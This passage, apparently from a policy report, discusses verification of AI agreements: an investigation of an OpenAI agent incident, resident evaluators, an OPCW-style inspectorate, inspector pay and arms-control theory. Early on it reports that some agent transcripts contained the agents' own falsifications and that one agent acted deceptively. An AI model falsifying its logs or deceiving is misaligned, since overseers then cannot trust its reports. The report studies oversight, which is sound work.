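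OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, except for a general account of the terms. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported no important removals other than those marked in the text. This arrangement resembles managed access, but OpenAI had no duty to let anyone in or to offer other evidence in place of what it withheld, as a government does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

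Roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated also contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. Inspectors of AI developers therefore have to consider that even an honest developer's logs may be wrong, a problem that inspectors counting missiles rarely face.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, readers quoted the full report to raise further concerns. The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and a model from the same family had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Some readers argued that nobody should call the investigation independent when OpenAI could edit the findings and refuse access next time.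 That goes too far, since the investigators published much that embarrassed the company, but OpenAI's control over the findings and future access is a good reason not to treat such a visit as a treaty inspection.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even a thorough investigation of one incident would leave most of country A's questions about B unanswered, because A would be looking for models that B had never mentioned, whereas the investigators were explaining a known event at a company that had admitted it.

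### Evaluators who stay

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, an American bill, would give government evaluators a permanent place inside AI companies. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Resident evaluators could notice a problem as it developed, and they would not need an invitation. They would also learn which records mattered and which employees understood them. But they might come to see things as the company does. To reduce this risk, the US nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at any one commercial power station.

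American evaluators in American companies would give a foreign government better evidence for mutual recognition, but they would not replace inspection. They would work for the US government, which might not want to tell China about a dangerous weakness in an American model. If China had its own evaluators in its companies, the two governments could exchange findings. They could also let each other's evaluators accompany the domestic ones for part of their work, as the FDA's observers accompanied European inspectors. Neither government has proposed this.

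### Whose inspectors would go

The United States and China could inspect each other as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Both have frontier developers, so each could offer the other similar access, and both have the experts to use it. But the Americans best able to judge a Chinese model are AI researchers, many of whom work for the developer's competitors and could pass on any clever training method they noticed.

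An international inspectorate could bar its staff from working for developers for some years, and countries without frontier companies could use its findings. But it would also spread knowledge of the inspected models to people from more countries. Sealed devices and a shared data centre would reduce this problem in both versions, because inspectors would handle results but not the secrets behind them.

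Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body for AI that would model its relations with industry on the OPCW's. As a first layer, it would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud computing use and data that developers volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites when something looked unusual or a member asked, and would routinely visit the most important ones. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. These automatic triggers are the most useful part of the proposal, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

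An automatic trigger still needs a threshold, and governments would argue about it. If the body checked 1,000 data centres daily with a method as good as the simulated power meter, which had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day-long observation, it would get about one false alarm a day. Inspecting a site after every false alarm would mean about 365 visits a year, compared with the OPCW's 241 industry inspections before the pandemic, and almost all of them would find nothing. Such frequent visits could be an advantage if they made inspections seem routine. But the body would have to resolve most alarms remotely, and its officials would then be deciding which countries to investigate, which the trigger was supposed to avoid.

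B would also control much of the data, and could report false figures for a state-owned electricity grid or stop volunteering information. The body would need its own meters and intelligence from other countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want the treaty to protect countries' own monitoring systems, known as national technical means, from interference. All ten such clauses in their dataset come from treaties between two countries, so including one in a treaty with many members would be new.

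Recruiting and training inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million. Paying 275 inspectors, about the number at the IAEA who regularly travel, would cost at most $36 million a year at IAEA and OPCW rates and at least $138 million at the engineers' rates. The difference of roughly $100 million would be large for an international organisation but small compared with what developers spend on computing. Some experts would accept less for work they thought important. The inspectorate would also have to retrain its staff constantly, because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold.

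### When access reveals too much

All these designs face an objection from research on arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough for one country to catch the other cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country gains a dangerous military advantage. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two countries will not agree to limit their arms, even if both would be better off with an agreement that worked.

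In their model, B can secretly try to build a weapon. In each period, the attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it does not, A detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the lower value that governments place on future benefits, B will keep the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the most that A can offer B for complying, which B loses if its cheating is discovered. *G* is B's gain from succeeding, compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The right-hand side is then 5, so A has to detect an unsuccessful attempt at least 44% of the time. If satellites and spies would detect only 20% of unsuccessful attempts, A needs inspectors. But if inspectors who could detect 44% would also learn how to disable B's defences, B will refuse them.

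Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but countries agreed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

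The theory is hard to test because it is hard to measure how dangerous access would have been except by looking at whether governments accepted it. Coe and Vaynman's evidence from what officials wrote at the time helps address this problem. The theory also fits the inspections that did happen, since the Americans learned little about how to destroy warheads by counting them under covers.

AI makes the first requirement harder to meet. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is especially difficult when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, because inspectors need closer access to tell them apart, and when the uses are intertwined, because that access exposes more unrelated secrets. AI has both problems. The same chips can train a medical model or one that attacks computer networks, and one model may serve both hospitals and an army.

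The A-and-B rule avoids part of the first problem because inspectors would only have to decide whether B had declared and tested a model before wide deployment, not whether the model was civilian or military. They could answer some of the narrower questions without learning much else. For example, a matching fingerprint shows that two sets of weights are the same but reveals little more, and a count of chips shows how large a data centre is but not what it is computing.

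Test results are more sensitive. Fifty scores are too little data to contain a model's weights, but A might learn from one of them that B's model is unusually good at breaking into networks. B could ask for only a pass or fail to be reported, which would hide how strong the model was. A might reasonably worry that the pass mark was too low, so the two sides would have to agree on it beforehand. Even then, if a model failed, A would learn that B probably had a useful weapon. B would therefore have an incentive to test its models privately and submit only those it expected to pass, which would be acceptable as long as it did not deploy the others.

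Monitoring devices can protect secrets better than human inspectors, but B has to believe that the devices do only what A says they do. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage. A power meter that shows when B trains models may also show when B's army is unusually busy. B could reduce this risk by inspecting the meter, delaying the data and sending A only the result of an agreed calculation. The delay wouldn't matter if A were checking last month's training, but it would if A needed to stop a deployment planned for tomorrow.

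The most practical way to deal with intertwined uses is to separate them. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors could visit without seeing it. They also suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. Separation is cheap to plan into a new data centre but expensive once a centre already serves several ministries. Separation would not help if the military AI model itself were the secret.

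Governments might therefore start with commercial data centres and leave military ones out. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares this approach to the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because checking for them would have been intrusive. A similar AI agreement could still cover the models that most people use. But each country would have to accept that the other might be training an undeclared model in a military data centre, where inspectors could not go.
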